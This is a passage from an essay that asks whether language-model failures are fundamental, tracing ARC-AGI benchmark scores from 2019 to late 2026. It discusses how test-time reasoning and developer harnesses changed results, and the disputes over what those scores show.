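Another way to estimate how long failures will last is to look at their supposed causes. Song and colleagues did this in their February 2026 survey, which separates fundamental failures from those confined to one field and those that come and go when the wording changes. The failures they class as fundamental include trouble with keeping track of information, suppressing a habitual response and switching between rules. They trace these partly to how transformers spread attention over a complicated input and partly to next-word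 prediction.

The survey also reports that biases often return in a new context after developers have reduced them. That fits Queen and Zou's results fairly well, since many biases weakened or persisted and few disappeared.

The survey's claims about abilities have held up less well. It lists poor abstract reasoning as a fundamental failure, including difficulty working out a rule from a few cases. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

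For several years, ARC-AGI was some of the best evidence for a fundamental limit. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the largest language models grew by a factor of more than 10,000 from 2020 to early 2024, yet the best score stayed at around 34%. A score that stays flat for years is much stronger evidence of a limit than a failure that is still becoming rarer. A public competition in 2024 raised the best score to 55.5%, but nobody reached the 85% needed for the $600,000 grand prize. The organisers concluded in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that this was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

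They were right to add "yet". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was solving more than 96% of the original puzzles, at about $7 each. The main change was that systems did far more work on each puzzle after seeing it, for example by reasoning at length or by training the network further on the puzzle's own examples. The long plateau had shown that larger models alone weren't enough, but not how soon a different method would arrive.

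### From 3% to 95.8%

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% by early 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The failure rate fell from 97% to about 4% in eighteen months. About 75% of people who try a given puzzle solve it.

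The 3% score was weak evidence of a limit from the start. ARC's organisers release a harder test whenever models get good at the last one, so models will score low on a new test at first whether they are near a limit or improving quickly. How scores change afterwards is more informative.

Small systems have nearly caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition, which allows only limited hardware and no internet access, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Another top entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a free Chinese model on four modest graphics processors. Several agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) credits many design and training choices rather than any single one, so this is evidence about what language models can do with help,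 and much less about scaling.

High scores also don't show how the models find their answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that models and people use, because a model could get a grid right with a rule that happens to work only for that puzzle.

### How much of a low score comes from the test?

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need on their first attempt, so a model loses points if it finishes a game but takes more actions than people need.

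| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The first two scores come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, and the last comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

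Part of the early failure came from the set-up. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the standard set-up.

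Zeng and colleagues went further by having models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and plan with it. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model. The researchers gave the model a second try, with more reasoning, at any game where it scored below 80, and kept the better score. That probably helped, but it can hardly account for most of the 82-point gain.

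Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is suspicious of the 99.9% for this reason. The objection is stronger against Zeng and colleagues' set-up, which supplies a method for working out the rules, than against OpenAI's. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapted set-up preserves the model's own reasoning and condenses long conversations. This arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, because people who play the games also remember what they were just thinking. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model saves, and its score is still the better guide for anyone who plans to use the model that way.

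The adapted set-up can't explain the rise from 7.78% to 79% on the standard one, so the models themselves must have improved as well. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. These results bear directly on Marcus's complaint that language models have no model of the world. A game on a small grid is far simpler than the physical world, but GPT-6 Astra had to work out the game's rules from scratch and apparently did so.
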